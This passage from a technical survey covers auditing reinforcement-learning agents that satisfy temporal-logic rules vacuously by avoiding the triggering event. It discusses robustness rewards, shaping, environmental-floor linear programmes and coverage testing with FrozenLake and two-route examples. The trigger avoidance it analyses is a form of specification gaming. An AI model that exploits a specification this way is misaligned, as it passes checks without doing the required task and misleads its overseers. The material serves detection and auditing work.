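The incentive also exists when the agent is failing. In *RTAMT*, a paper on a software tool for computing robustness, Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025) discuss a rule that every request must lead to a grant within five time units. In one example, the request signal is 1 above its threshold and the grant signal is 2 below, so the rule scores max(−1, −2) = −1. They point out that the easiest way to satisfy the rule is to lower the request signal until the rule holds vacuously. Lowering it by 2 raises the score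 to +1. Raising the grant signal doesn't change the score until the rise exceeds 1, and a score of +1 requires a rise of 3. A learner that follows small improvements in reward will therefore change the trigger first.

The tool can also hold the request fixed and score only the grant. The failing example then gets −2, and an episode with no request gets infinity. A tester can use the infinite score to spot a vacuous pass. But if this score were the training reward, no behaviour could score higher than avoiding the request.

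*Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, 2026) presents a method that trains on robustness. The method places signal temporal logic formulas in a tree whose branches require subtasks in order, in parallel, as alternatives or repeatedly. At each step, the agent's reward is the change in the robustness of the trace so far, minus a penalty for breaking safety rules, plus a term for progress on parallel subtasks. With the default settings, these rewards add up to the final robustness minus the safety penalties, apart from a scale factor and a constant the agent cannot influence.

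The method does not address avoidance, and none of its six test tasks contains a trigger and a response. The tasks are to reach a target, visit two targets in order, repeat such visits, and reach a target while avoiding obstacles. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner use the same rules for "not" and "or", so an implication in one of their trees would get the same maximum. They prove that in a deterministic environment, if some episode from each starting state achieves a positive score, every policy with the highest return satisfies the specification. However, a policy that avoids the trigger also satisfies the specification, and it has the higher return if its margin is larger.

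In a random environment, training can favour avoidance even if it lowers the satisfaction probability. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner warn that a policy that usually succeeds by a large margin can outscore one that always succeeds by a small margin. Suppose the cart that stays away scores 3 in 90% of episodes, but breaks the rule and scores just under 0 in the rest. Its average score is about 2.7, compared with 0.4 for the cart that always complies.

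Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's safety penalty could add to the problem because it checks each safety rule only on the current step. For the rule "whenever A, B must follow within five steps", it would penalise every step on which A holds and B does not, even if B arrived in time. They did remove a different source of vacuous success, the option in the original trees to request "up to n" repetitions of a task. They describe such requests as trivial to satisfy and require a fixed number instead.

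### Why shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged

Bacchiani also trains with shaping that rewards progress towards acceptance. It assigns a *potential* Φ to each combination of step number, environment state and remaining formula. After each move, the agent receives the change in potential, on top of the acceptance reward. All accepting endings have potential a, and all failed endings have a lower potential b.

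Bacchiani proves that the optimal policies under this reward are exactly those under the acceptance reward alone. Over an episode, every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the shaping rewards sum to Φ(end) − Φ(start). Let R be the acceptance reward and P the policy's satisfaction probability. The average return is then:

R·P + a·P + b·(1 − P) − average Φ(start) = (R + a − b)·P + constant

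The last term is constant because the policy does not affect where episodes start. Since R + a − b is positive, the return rises exactly when P rises, so the same policies maximise both.

The proof depends on the base reward. Müller and Kudenko explain that the potential must normally be 0 at the end of an episode, because any potential left over could change which policy is best. Bacchiani's potential can be nonzero at the end without this problem because both the leftover amount and the base reward depend only on acceptance. Adding the same potential to a native reward could change the optimal policies.

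The lemma means that shaping cannot remove a tie between avoiding and complying, but it can influence which one the agent learns. Wiewiora proves that a Q-learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose table starts with the potentials added to its entries. If both have had the same experiences, they also choose their next move with the same probabilities, provided that the choice depends only on differences between entries. Shaping therefore acts like a different starting point. (In Bacchiani's version, the two final potentials also act like extra reward at the end.)

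Suppose the potential is minus the number of automaton changes still needed to satisfy the FrozenLake formula. It is −1 at the start, −2 when a reset is outstanding and 0 at acceptance. The path through act gives shaping rewards of −1 at act, +1 at reset and +1 at the goal, while the path around act gives +1 at the goal. Both paths total 1, but the player that steps on act is penalised first.

Under Müller and Kudenko's condition for early learning without discounting, a move's entry rises after the first try if its shaped reward is positive and falls if it is negative. The first step onto act would therefore make the player less likely to repeat it, which suggests that shaping should increase avoidance. In Bacchiani's FrozenLake runs, however, shaping led to less avoidance than the acceptance reward alone, so the first few updates are evidently not enough to predict the final policy.

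### When reward draws the agent into the trigger

Other kinds of shaping can favour the trigger. If a designer gives a reward of 0.1 for every change of automaton state, the path through act yields 0.3 and the path around it yields 0.1. The player could collect even more by alternating between act and reset before heading for the goal. Li and colleagues cite a similar example in which a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes learns to make a mess first. Potential-based shaping prevents this because, as Wiewiora notes, a loop through the same states brings no net gain.

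Native reward can have the same effect. Suppose the right-hand route in the two-route example also carries a native reward of 0.2. It is then worth 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 and the left route 1, so the agent triggers the obligation in every episode and fails in a tenth of them. If training used the native reward alone, the agent would still go right but would have no reason to respond. In Bacchiani's version of the Safe Interruptibility test, the native reward favours pressing a button that the formula forbids, and most agents trained on that reward alone pressed it.

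An engineer who sees these failures might give the acceptance reward more weight. With weight λ, the left route is worth λ and the right route 0.9λ + 0.2, so the agent switches to the left route once λ exceeds 2. The failures stop because the agent now avoids the trigger, and its response is no better than before. Shah and colleagues prove more generally that if there is a gap between the best policies for the specification and all others, a large enough weight ensures that the agent picks one of the best, and native reward only decides which one. If the response always succeeded, the two routes would tie on the specification, and even a small native reward on the right would make the agent take that route and respond to the trigger.

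Avoiding the trigger can also be risky. If the left route passed close to holes and succeeded only 85% of the time, the acceptance reward alone would favour the right route.

The specification itself can also require the trigger. Li and colleagues trained a robot arm to place bread in a toaster, with the rule that once the gripper reached the slot, it had to stay open from the next step on. Never reaching the slot would have satisfied this rule, but another part of the formula required the gripper to get there eventually. The robustness of a conjunction is the minimum of its parts' robustness, so staying away from the slot gave a negative score however well the robot did on the first rule. The trained robot succeeded in all ten trials.

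## Calculating whether the environment forced the avoidance

Suppose a trained player satisfies the FrozenLake formula in every episode and never steps on act, so its conditional vacuity score for reset is 1. The player may have avoided act even though an equally successful path went through it, or there may have been no such path, for example because holes surround act or every episode ends before a player could get from act to reset. The score is 1 in both cases because it depends only on what this player did.

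If the environment is a finite model with known probabilities, an engineer can calculate what other policies could have done. Bacchiani defines the *environmental floor* as the lowest conditional vacuity score of any policy whose satisfaction probability is at least a chosen threshold, η. The trained policy's score minus the floor is the avoidable part of its score. If the score is 1 and the floor is 0, some other policy succeeds often enough and needs the response in every success. If the floor is 1, every policy that succeeds often enough succeeds only vacuously.

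### Tracking both formulas at once

The score is the probability of satisfying the strengthened formula divided by the probability of satisfying the original, both under the same policy. To compute both probabilities, each state of the model must record the environment's state and what each formula still requires. Progression, the step-by-step rewriting described earlier, can handle both formulas at the same time.

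In FrozenLake, the original formula has five possible remainders. The strengthened formula ("reach the goal, avoid the holes, never let act occur") has three: goal not yet reached, goal reached, and violated. Only seven of the fifteen pairs can occur, because a reset can be outstanding only after act, and act permanently violates the strengthened formula. A 4×4 map has 16 squares, so there are at most 112 combined states at each step.

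The final state then shows whether an episode was a vacuous success (both formulas hold), a witness (only the original holds) or a failure (neither holds).

On slippery ice, the program must read the labels of the square where the player actually lands, which is the rule Bacchiani follows. If it read the labels of the square the player was leaving, it would never read the last square of an episode, which is often the goal.

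### Turning the search into a linear programme

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its moves, so searching directly over those move probabilities is a difficult non-linear problem. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) avoids this by describing a policy with one variable for each state and action, equal to the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state. In an episode of fixed length, with the step number included in the state, no state can occur twice, so each variable is a probability.

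At the first step, the variables for each state must add up to the probability of starting there. At every later step, they must add up to the probability of reaching that state from the previous step. For eight moves on the 4×4 map, this takes at most 112 × 4 × 8 = 3,584 variables.

Let P be the probability that the original formula holds at the end and S the probability that the strengthened one does. Each is a sum of the probabilities arriving in certain final states, so each is a linear function of the variables. The score S/P is not linear, but the engineer can pick a candidate score v and ask whether any policy satisfies all of these conditions:

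- the variables balance and none is negative;
- P ≥ η;
- S ≤ v·P.

Because v is now a fixed number, every condition is linear. The engineer can therefore check whether a solution exists by using a *linear programme*, which standard software solves efficiently. If a solution exists, the floor is at most v, and otherwise it is higher. The engineer can then find the floor by *bisection*, repeatedly halving the range that contains it, as with conditional probabilities.

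The two-route agent's left route always succeeds without the trigger, and its right route always triggers the obligation and succeeds 90% of the time. If the agent goes right in a share w of episodes, then P = 1 − 0.1w and S = 1 − w. If the engineer requires a satisfaction probability of at least 0.95, w can be at most 0.5, where S is 0.5 and P is 0.95. A candidate score of 0.5 fails because S would have to be at most 0.475. A candidate of 0.75 passes because S can be as high as 0.7125. The next three candidates, 0.625, 0.5625 and 0.53125, also pass, and 0.515625 fails. These six tests place the floor between 0.516 and 0.531. The exact value is 0.5/0.95, or about 0.526.

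The solution also contains a policy that the engineer can run and inspect. In each state, the policy chooses an action with probability equal to that action's share of the state's total. Here both variables are 0.5, so the policy goes right half the time. Etessami and colleagues prove that remembering more than the combined state can't achieve a better pair of probabilities, so the search can leave out policies that do. The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment but, in the worst case, doubly exponential in the length of the formulas.

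Without the requirement on P, the lowest score would be an ordinary minimum conditional probability, which Češka and colleagues can compute without a linear programme. Their method can also stop early if the same policy is best at both ends of the remaining interval, because that policy is then best everywhere in between and one division gives the exact answer. In ordinary computer arithmetic, the older restart method gave wrong results on 171 of their 318 benchmarks, while their best version was always correct. But a minimum with no requirement on success is of little use to an auditor, because a policy can score 0 by failing 999 times in 1,000 and triggering the obligation in its one success.

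Some cases don't need a linear programme. Bacchiani skips the calculation for parts such as goal and hole, whose score is 0 under every policy, and in some cases enumerates fixed sequences of actions. Eight moves in four directions give 65,536 sequences. In an environment with one start state and no randomness, one witness among them makes the floor 0 at every threshold, because a policy can follow that sequence every time. If there are successful sequences but no witness, the floor is 1. The floor can be between 0 and 1 only when the environment involves chance. In deterministic FrozenLake, the path through act is a witness, so the floor for reset is 0.

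### How the success requirement changes the floor

The two-route agent's score is (1 − w)/(1 − 0.1w), which falls as the agent goes right more often. The floor is therefore the score at the largest w that the threshold η allows, which is 10 − 9/η for thresholds between 0.9 and 1.

| Required satisfaction | Largest share going right | Environmental floor | Avoidable part for an agent that always goes left |
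|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent and the environment are the same in every row, but the agent's avoidance looks like a free choice at a satisfaction threshold of 0.90 and looks forced at 1.00. An engineer who requires perfect satisfaction will find that the environment forced the avoidance, when the requirement itself ruled out the triggering route.

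If the right route succeeded 999 times in 1,000, the floor would be 0 for every threshold up to 0.999 but 1 at a threshold of 1.00. If the route never failed, the floor would be 0 at 1.00 too. A tiny error in the model's probabilities can therefore reverse the conclusion at 1.00, so engineers should calculate the floor at several thresholds and report all the results.

A threshold can also be too high for any policy to reach. In Bacchiani's version of the Safe Interruptibility test, the highest possible satisfaction probability is 0.5, so no policy meets a threshold of 0.95 and the floor is undefined. The threshold should not exceed the audited policy's own satisfaction probability either. An agent that always goes right has a score of 0 and a satisfaction probability of 0.9. Against the floor for 0.95, its "avoidable part" would be −0.53, which has no useful meaning.

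The formula alone can make the floor 1. If a specification says both "whenever A, eventually B" and "A never occurs", the first rule is redundant in every environment. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* calls a specification inherently vacuous if a simpler one is equivalent to it, and proves that this is the same as being satisfied vacuously in all systems. An engineer who finds a floor of 1 should therefore first check whether the original and strengthened formulas are equivalent, which requires no model of the environment.

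An engineer who only needs to know whether the agent could have met the trigger more often can solve one linear programme, with no bisection. It finds the highest trigger rate compatible with the required satisfaction probability. This works if the combined state records whether the trigger has occurred, because the trigger rate is then a linear function of the variables. For the two-route agent, with a required probability of 0.95, the highest trigger rate is 0.5.

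### Policies that never randomise

The floor of 0.53 requires a policy that chooses its route at random, which an agent that always picks the action with the highest entry in its table can't do. If the agent always goes left, its score is 1, and if it always goes right, its satisfaction probability is 0.9, below the required 0.95. The floor for deterministic policies at this threshold is therefore 1, so such an agent can't avoid the 0.47 that the report's table lists as avoidable.

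Engineers often have good reasons to rule out randomness. Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs*, note that it makes faults harder to reproduce and is unwelcome in medical applications. They also show that deciding whether a deterministic policy without extra memory can reach given targets is NP-complete, even for two targets, so no known method is fast in every case. They encode each choice of action as a whole-number variable and solve the resulting *mixed integer linear programme* with optimisation software, which let them approximate the achievable trade-offs for models with tens of thousands of states.

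The lower bound from the ordinary linear programme still holds for an agent that acts deterministically. If the agent's score equals the bound, the agent could not have done better. If the score is higher, it may be that only a randomised policy could do better, and the engineer needs the harder calculation to find out.

### Comparing policies that perform equally well

The floor also doesn't account for native return. Suppose the response on the right route never fails, but the route is slow and earns a native return of 0.2, compared with 1 on the left. The floor is now 0 at every threshold, so an agent that always goes left gets an avoidable part of 1, even though reaching the floor would have cut its return by four-fifths.

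Bacchiani therefore adds a second measure, *matched-reference excess*, which is the audited policy's score minus the average score of other trained policies that perform about equally well. A policy counts as a match if its satisfaction probability is within 0.02 of the audited policy's and its native return differs from the audited policy's by at most 5% of the range between the lowest and highest returns. A positive excess means that the audited policy is more vacuous than its matches are on average. In the slow-route example, the range is 0.8, so matches must have a return within 0.04 of 1. They can go right in at most 5% of episodes, and their scores are at least 0.95. The agent that always goes left therefore has an excess of at most 0.05.

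Bacchiani leaves the audited policy out of the average, because including it would move the average towards its own score. If a policy with a score of 1 has four matches with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, its excess is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Including the policy would reduce the excess to 0.6.

The measure's weakness is that it depends on which policies the engineer happened to train. Suppose 50 matched policies always avoid the trigger and 50 always meet it and comply. Each avoiding policy has an excess of about 0.51. If the engineer trains 100 more that all avoid the trigger, the excess falls to 0.25, although none of the original policies has changed. If every trained policy avoids the trigger, the excess is 0 for all of them, even if an equally good complying policy exists.

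Bacchiani's "invariance" label means that the environment fixes the role of a part of the formula. The label applies if either the floor shows this or all the learned policies agree. Only the floor supports that conclusion, because the learners might also agree because they all find the avoiding route first.

Including a minimum native return in the floor calculation would avoid this problem. The engineer can add it as a condition in the linear programme because expected return is also a linear function of the same variables. In the slow-route example, requiring a return of at least 0.96 raises the floor from 0 to 0.95, so the avoidable part is 0.05. This calculation needs no other trained policies. Bacchiani's floor does not include this condition, but software for finding policies under several objectives is well established. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker,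 2025) lists three mature general tools for analysing such models: PRISM, Storm and the Modest toolset. It also describes mobile robots in offices and care homes that repeatedly solved problems with several objectives as their maps changed.

### Large, continuous and unknown environments

The exact calculation requires a complete list of states and the probability of every transition. A robot with ten sensor readings, each rounded to one of 100 levels, already has 10²⁰ possible states, not counting those the formulas add. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) warn in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that pairing a model with an automaton can make the model exponentially larger, which makes exact checking infeasible for long tasks or detailed observations. Regular structure can help a great deal. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite an analysis of Bluetooth models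 with more than 10¹⁰ states, although those models contained no choices for a policy to make.

For larger environments, Bacchiani proposes replacing each exact quantity with an estimate. An engineer could estimate the satisfaction probability and the vacuity score from sampled episodes, and match policies whose behaviour summaries are similar. For the floor, Bacchiani suggests constrained optimisation on samples, statistical model checking, or verification methods that learn about the model as they explore it. None of these has yet been tested as part of the audit.

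The floor is the hardest of these quantities to estimate, because it concerns every possible policy. *Statistical model checking* simulates many runs and gives the result a margin of error. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, it works particularly well when no choices remain open and the time horizon is finite. A trained policy in fixed-length episodes meets these conditions, but a search for the best alternative policy does not.

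The engineer could instead train a second agent to meet the trigger as often as possible while still satisfying the formula often enough. If this agent succeeds, its score is an upper bound on the floor, apart from sampling error, and a low score shows that avoidance was not forced. If it fails, the floor remains unknown, because training may have missed a good policy. For example, Bacchiani found tasks on which the acceptance reward never produced a satisfying policy, while shaping did so in every run.

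Bacchiani considers exact methods most valuable for small, safety-critical components such as protocol controllers, task monitors and *shields* (which block an agent's unsafe actions). For a large robot, an engineer might therefore model only the part that handles the trigger and its response. The floor calculated from that model would apply to the whole robot only if the model preserved every way to reach the trigger and every way the response could fail.

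## Coverage of the task automaton and of the policy's decisions

An engineer who has a trained agent but no model of its environment can still record episodes and note which parts of the specification they exercised. The engineer can also change one of the agent's decisions and measure whether the agent still satisfies the formula as often. Both ideas come from software and hardware testing, and they give different information about an agent that avoids a trigger.

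### Marking what the tests exercised

Model checking examines every run of a system, whereas testing examines only a few. Ball and Kupferman therefore distinguish two ways a passing set of tests can be vacuous: *weak vacuity*, where the tests never exercised some element of the specification, and *strong vacuity*, where no run of the system can exercise it. An engineer who finds weak vacuity should write more tests. If none of them exercises the element, the vacuity may be strong, meaning that some behaviour the specification's author expected cannot happen.

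In one of their settings, the specification is a *monitor*, an automaton that reads the system's inputs and outputs step by step and gets stuck when the system breaks a rule. Its elements are its transitions, and a transition made no difference if the tests would still pass without it. For a deterministic monitor, which never has a choice of transitions, finding these takes almost no extra work. The tester runs the tests and marks each transition the monitor takes. Deleting a marked transition would leave the monitor stuck on the test that used it, while deleting an unmarked one would change nothing. (A non-deterministic monitor might get past the gap by another transition, so the tester has to delete each transition in turn and repeat the tests.)

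Their main example is a circuit that must acknowledge every request immediately or within the next two steps. The monitor has three states: no request is waiting, a request has waited one step, or a request has waited two steps. At each step the circuit's labels can be "request", "acknowledgement", both or neither, which makes twelve combinations of state and labels. Ten have a transition, and the other two are violations.

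Three short tests pass and take every transition of the circuit, which meets the usual standard for thoroughness, but they take only five of the monitor's ten transitions. One of the transitions they miss is for an acknowledgement that arrives two steps after a request, with no new request at the same moment. A designer who investigates why will find that the circuit sends an acknowledgement only together with a new request. This is strong vacuity, and it leads to the bug, which is that the circuit never acknowledges a request if no other request follows it. The tests missed this because they always sent another request within two steps or ended first.

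Ball and Kupferman give a similar example from software. A program is supposed to replace every "01" in a string with "21", and the input 01101000 exercises all of its branches and produces the right output. The function that checks the output has a branch for "001", which this input doesn't exercise. The simplest input that should exercise that branch is 001, and the program's output for it is wrong.

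For a trained agent, the system under test is the policy together with its environment, so strong vacuity means that no episode under this policy can take the transition. Whether another policy could take it is a separate question, covered by the environmental floor.

### The two paths on the automaton

The automaton for the FrozenLake reset rule, G (act → F reset), needs only two states. It starts in "clear", moves to "outstanding" when it reads act, and returns to "clear" when it reads reset. An episode satisfies the rule if the automaton is in "clear" when the episode ends.

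```
              act
   clear  ---------->  outstanding
          <----------
             reset
```

All other labels leave the state unchanged. No square on the map carries both labels, so there are six transitions. Each eight-move path passes through nine squares and therefore takes nine transitions, counting repeats:

| State before | Label | State after | Path through act | Path round act |
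|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | neither | clear | 5 | 9 |
| clear | act | outstanding | 1 | 0 |
| clear | reset | clear | 0 | 0 |
| outstanding | neither | outstanding | 2 | 0 |
| outstanding | act | outstanding | 0 | 0 |
| outstanding | reset | clear | 1 | 0 |

The path through act marks four transitions, and the path around it marks one. A successful episode that enters "outstanding" has to leave it by the transition in the last row, so a successful episode marks that row exactly when it is a witness for reset. Unlike the vacuity check, the table also shows that neither path steps on act a second time before the reset. An agent that fails only in that situation would pass on both paths.

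Coverage percentages need more careful reading because they depend on the automaton. On the five-state automaton for the whole FrozenLake formula, the path through act visits three states (60%) and the path around it visits two (40%). No successful episode can visit the remaining two states, so a successful episode can score at most 60%. On the two-state automaton, the same two paths score 100% and 50%. A list of the unmarked transitions is more useful than either pair of percentages.

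A mark, like a single witness, doesn't show how often the agent took a transition. Engineers should therefore count how many successful episodes and how many failed episodes take each transition. The trigger rate is the share of all episodes that take the transition from "clear" to "outstanding".

### Searching for tests that fill the gaps

Unmarked transitions show what the tests have missed, but finding a test that takes them can be hard. In *Adaptive Testing for Specification Coverage*, Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues (2020) automate the search for such tests when a system has numerical inputs and outputs. They translate a formula of signal temporal logic into an automaton and measure *location coverage*, the share of its states that the tests visit, and *transition coverage*, the share of its transitions that the tests take.

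Their example rule has two inputs, a and b, and two outputs, c and d. Whenever a has been at least 4 for two steps, then within one more step c must reach 4 if b is zero or negative, and d must reach 6 if b is positive. The automaton has five locations, including an error location for violations, and fourteen transitions. On a system that can break the rule, two tests of three steps each together visit three locations and take five transitions without breaking it, which gives 60% location coverage and 36% transition coverage. When the software then searched for full transition coverage, it reached the error location in two ways, one for each half of the rule, within 133 simulations.

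Another system in the same study always obeys the rule, and the software could cover only 40% of the locations. It could not reach the error location, because the system never breaks the rule, or the locations for a delayed response, because the system always responds at once. Low coverage can therefore be correct, since covering every location, including the error location, would have proved that the system can break the rule.

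The search works like a game in which the tester chooses the inputs and the system chooses the outputs. From some locations, the tester can force the automaton a step closer to the target. From others, that step requires a particular output from the system, so an optimiser tries different inputs until one produces it. Bartocci and colleagues tested the search on an aircraft elevator controller with 426 internal state variables. The elevator had to settle close to the commanded position in time after the pilot moved the control sharply and then held it. The search visited 110 of the automaton's 241 locations (46%) in 12,986 simulations, while random inputs visited 10 (4%) in 12,000. With the error location as its only target, the search found a violation after 32 simulations. A standard method, which looks for the whole input sequence with the lowest robustness, found no violation in 12,000.

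This approach needs inputs that the tester can vary. Deterministic FrozenLake has none, because the map and the start are fixed and the player makes every move. One episode therefore shows everything the trained policy will do, and repeating it leaves the same transitions unmarked. Bacchiani found the same gap in Taxi, a grid game in which a cab collects and delivers a passenger. Entering a maintenance area created an obligation to visit a particular location later, but none of the trained policies entered the area. Bacchiani advises engineers to add tests that force the triggering event. One way is to override the agent's action when it would turn away from the area.

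### Changing one decision

Hardware engineers had reason to alter the system instead of counting visits because, as Ball and Kupferman note, a model checker may visit every reachable part of a design, whether or not that part affects the result. In *Coverage estimation for symbolic model checking*, Hoskote, Kam and colleagues (1999) pointed out that a bug can survive model checking if it violates none of the properties the engineers thought to verify, and proposed a measure of how complete a set of properties is. Their measure was an early version of the label-flipping check described above. Hoskote describes a version of the measure in a patent for Intel, and Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi followed the same approach in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*.

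A decision is the natural thing to modify in a trained agent. The engineer replaces the policy's action in one state, leaves the rest of the policy unchanged and recalculates the satisfaction probability. If the probability stays the same, the specification does not constrain that decision.

When the state includes the step number, an episode can visit each state at most once, and the effect of the change has a simple form:

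Drop in satisfaction probability = d × (q₁ − q₂)

Here d is the probability that an episode reaches the state. From that state, q₁ is the probability of satisfying the task if the agent takes the policy's own action, and q₂ is the probability if it takes the replacement action. In both cases, the policy makes all later decisions.

For the move that takes a complying player from act towards reset, q₁ is 1 and q₂ is 0 if a wrong move leaves too little time to recover. The drop is then 1 if the player crosses act in every episode and 0.01 if it does so in 1% of them. If the player never steps on act, d is 0, so the drop is 0 for every decision after act. Replacing all of those decisions with random moves would not change the satisfaction probability.

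The decision to avoid act is different, because the player does reach the square where it turns away. Call this square the fork, and let the path around act always succeed. What happens when the engineer sends the player onto act instead depends on the decisions that follow, so it helps to calculate q₂ twice, once with the agent's own later decisions and once with the best possible ones:

| q₂ with the agent's own decisions | q₂ with the best decisions | Interpretation |
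|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The agent can respond, and avoiding act was a free choice |
| 0 | 1 | A response was possible, but the agent has not learned it |
| 0 | 0 | No response was possible, so the agent had to avoid act |

In the first case, the satisfaction probability doesn't change. It also wouldn't change at a fork between two equally good paths around act, so the engineer should recalculate the trigger rate as well. Only a fork that leads to the trigger will raise that rate.

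Agents that learn on pairs of environment and automaton states can be expected to produce the second case, because they have separate table entries for the same square with and without a reset outstanding. Such an agent may have visited the last few squares before the goal thousands of times, but almost never with a reset outstanding. If it then lands on act, it has to choose its moves from entries that training has barely updated.

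Testers can force a trigger by starting an episode just beyond act instead of overruling the agent at the fork, but they must then also set the automaton to "outstanding". Otherwise the agent will behave as if no reset were required, and the test will cover nothing new.

### Finding the decisions that matter

Hana Chockler, who helped develop the hardware measures, is also an author of two studies on finding the important decisions in trained policies. One study's method requires only the ability to run the agent, while the other's requires a model of the environment.

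*Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) replaces the agent's actions in randomly chosen states with a default action, such as repeating the previous one. The random choice for each state is made when the agent first reaches it and holds for the rest of the run. Each run is then labelled a pass or a failure, usually according to whether the reward exceeded some level. Formulas borrowed from software debugging rank the states by how strongly the substitution is associated with failure.

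To test the ranking, Pouget and colleagues restored the policy's own actions in the top-ranked states and used the default everywhere else. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, restoring 31% of the states regained 90% of the original performance. In MiniGrid, a grid-navigation task, it took 49%. When the states were restored in random order, it took 65% in CartPole and 99% in MiniGrid. In six Atari games, the agent never got back to 90% using the ranking. They explain that the test runs missed many of the states in the larger games.

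Visit frequency was a poor guide to a state's importance. The pole is upright most of the time, but the decisions that matter come when it is about to fall. In the formula above, visit frequency corresponds only to d, not to the difference between q₁ and q₂.

The pass condition can be any yes-or-no property of a run, such as whether it satisfies a temporal-logic formula. A substituted action might then push a player that avoids act onto it, and the decisions that follow would get a score. However, the method gives the lowest possible score to any state that no run visits. A low rank can therefore mean either that a decision has no effect or that the tests never reached it, so the engineer should list unvisited states separately.

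Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, rank states by importance before looking at the policy. For each action in a state, they calculate the highest satisfaction probability that any policy could still achieve afterwards. The state's importance is the difference between this probability for its best and worst actions. Their method queries the policy in the most important states, fixes the chosen actions in the model, and recalculates the highest and lowest satisfaction probabilities still possible from every state. A state is safe once its lowest probability meets the required level, and unsafe once its highest falls below that level. The method then ranks the states again and repeats the process.

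The method is for safety properties such as "never enter the lava". The reset rule fits if ending an episode with a reset outstanding counts as entering a bad state. Suppose a player on the grid can cross act or go round it, and after crossing can go to the goal via reset or directly. At the first choice, both options can still lead to success with probability 1, so the importance is 0. After act, the best achievable probability of success is 1 via reset and 0 directly, so the importance is 1. The program therefore queries this decision first, even though the player never reaches it.

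If the answer is "via reset", every remaining option leads to success, and a single query has verified the whole model. If the answer is "directly", act becomes unsafe and the importance of the fork rises to 1. A second query then shows that the player goes around act, so the player is safe from the start square but unsafe from act onwards. The method therefore exposes an agent that avoids the trigger and can't respond to it. If the agent can respond, the program never queries its choice at the fork, so the engineer has to get the trigger rate from another source.

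Pranger and colleagues first tested this on a grid with lava, slippery tiles and 196 states (49 squares and four directions to face). They trained one policy from a fixed start and another from random starts. For the fixed-start policy, 33 queries were enough to classify 145 states as safe and 51 as unsafe, whereas random selection required querying almost all the states. The random-start policy was safe in every state from which safety was possible. The comparison covers only one policy of each kind, but the result fits the concern about forced triggers, since an agent that always starts in the same place gets little practice away from its usual path.

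The method also worked on larger problems. In a drone simulation with 25,517 states, Pranger and colleagues tested policies that other researchers had designed to be safe. At the two strongest wind settings, they found 15 and 775 states in which the policy was unsafe although a safe choice existed. For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, they grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group. This cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five, at the risk of missing unsafe behaviour in the untested states. The method currently handles only deterministic policies.

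### Choosing test cases that reach the response

More recent work on test suites could supply starting points beyond the trigger, although it doesn't use the specification to select them. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) look for start states that reveal common weaknesses in any policy for a given environment. They run several trained policies from each candidate state and keep the state only if at least one policy passes, because a test that no agent could pass doesn't measure an agent's quality. Among the states they keep, they prefer those that more policies fail, and they choose states that cover different kinds of behaviour.

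This filter can discard useful tests when avoidance is widespread. If one policy in five can respond to the trigger, a test that starts just beyond it gets a difficulty score of 0.8. If none of the five learned to respond, the score is 0 and the test is dropped, although it would have exposed a weakness that all five share. Where a model is available, calculating q₂ with the best possible decisions shows whether the test can be passed, even if none of the existing policies can pass it.

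An engineer can check immediate responses without running episodes. Marzari and colleagues describe *step-wise verification*, in which software checks whether any input in a given range makes the policy's neural network produce a forbidden action. In their example, the inputs are sensor readings with an obstacle directly ahead, and the forbidden action is moving forward. An agent can't pass this check by staying away from obstacles, because the engineer specifies the inputs. But the check covers only one decision at a time. "After act, eventually reset" requires a sequence of decisions, so checking it requires a method that follows the agent through its environment.

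### Why covering the environment's states is not enough

Coverage can also be measured without a specification. Kusari (2020), in *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, maps the states that an agent visits during training to points on a plane, lays a grid over them and reports the share of cells that contain a point. In CartPole, choosing start states that explore new areas increased this coverage by 19.5% and the reward by 42.3% after 1,000 episodes. Broad coverage may therefore help training, but an agent with broad coverage can still avoid a trigger.

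One reason is that the trigger may be a tiny part of the environment. A 4×4 map with four holes has twelve safe squares. Over many episodes with different starts, an agent could visit all of them except the one labelled "act". It would then have covered 92% of the safe squares without ever triggering the reset rule.

Coverage of squares also leaves out history. There are 22 combinations of square and history, because the player can be on eleven squares with no reset outstanding (all but act) and on eleven with a reset outstanding (all but reset). The avoiding player covers only the first eleven, or 50%. The gap between coverage of squares and coverage of combinations can be wider when the trigger is not a place. A delivery cart with a rule about slowing down near people could visit every spot in a warehouse without ever being near a person.

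Coverage during training can also mislead because it includes the agent's exploration. Random moves may take a FrozenLake learner onto act many times in early episodes, and those visits still count even if the final policy no longer goes there.

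## Estimating trigger rates and compliance from sampled episodes

To estimate how often a trained agent meets a trigger, an engineer has to fix the policy and record new episodes. In a large environment these episodes are often the only evidence, because Bacchiani's exact calculations need a complete model. The estimates depend on what the engineer logs and counts, and on how closely the test conditions match deployment.

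### Logging triggers and responses

*Process mining* is the analysis of event logs, the records that an organisation's software keeps of every case it handles, such as a hospital stay or a traffic fine. Researchers in this field have long had to check such logs against rules of the form "whenever A, eventually B". *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (Burattin, Maggi and Sperduti, 2015) gives a simple procedure. A program reads each trace from start to finish, adds every A to a list of pending triggers, and marks all the pending triggers as fulfilled when a B occurs. Any trigger still pending at the end of the trace is a violation. In the trace A, A, B, C, the single B fulfils both triggers, while in A, B, A, C the second A is a violation.

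The procedure can also compare the data attached to a trigger and a response before it matches them. Suppose a delivery cart must slow down for every person it approaches. If the log includes each person's identity, slowing down for one person won't count as slowing down for another.

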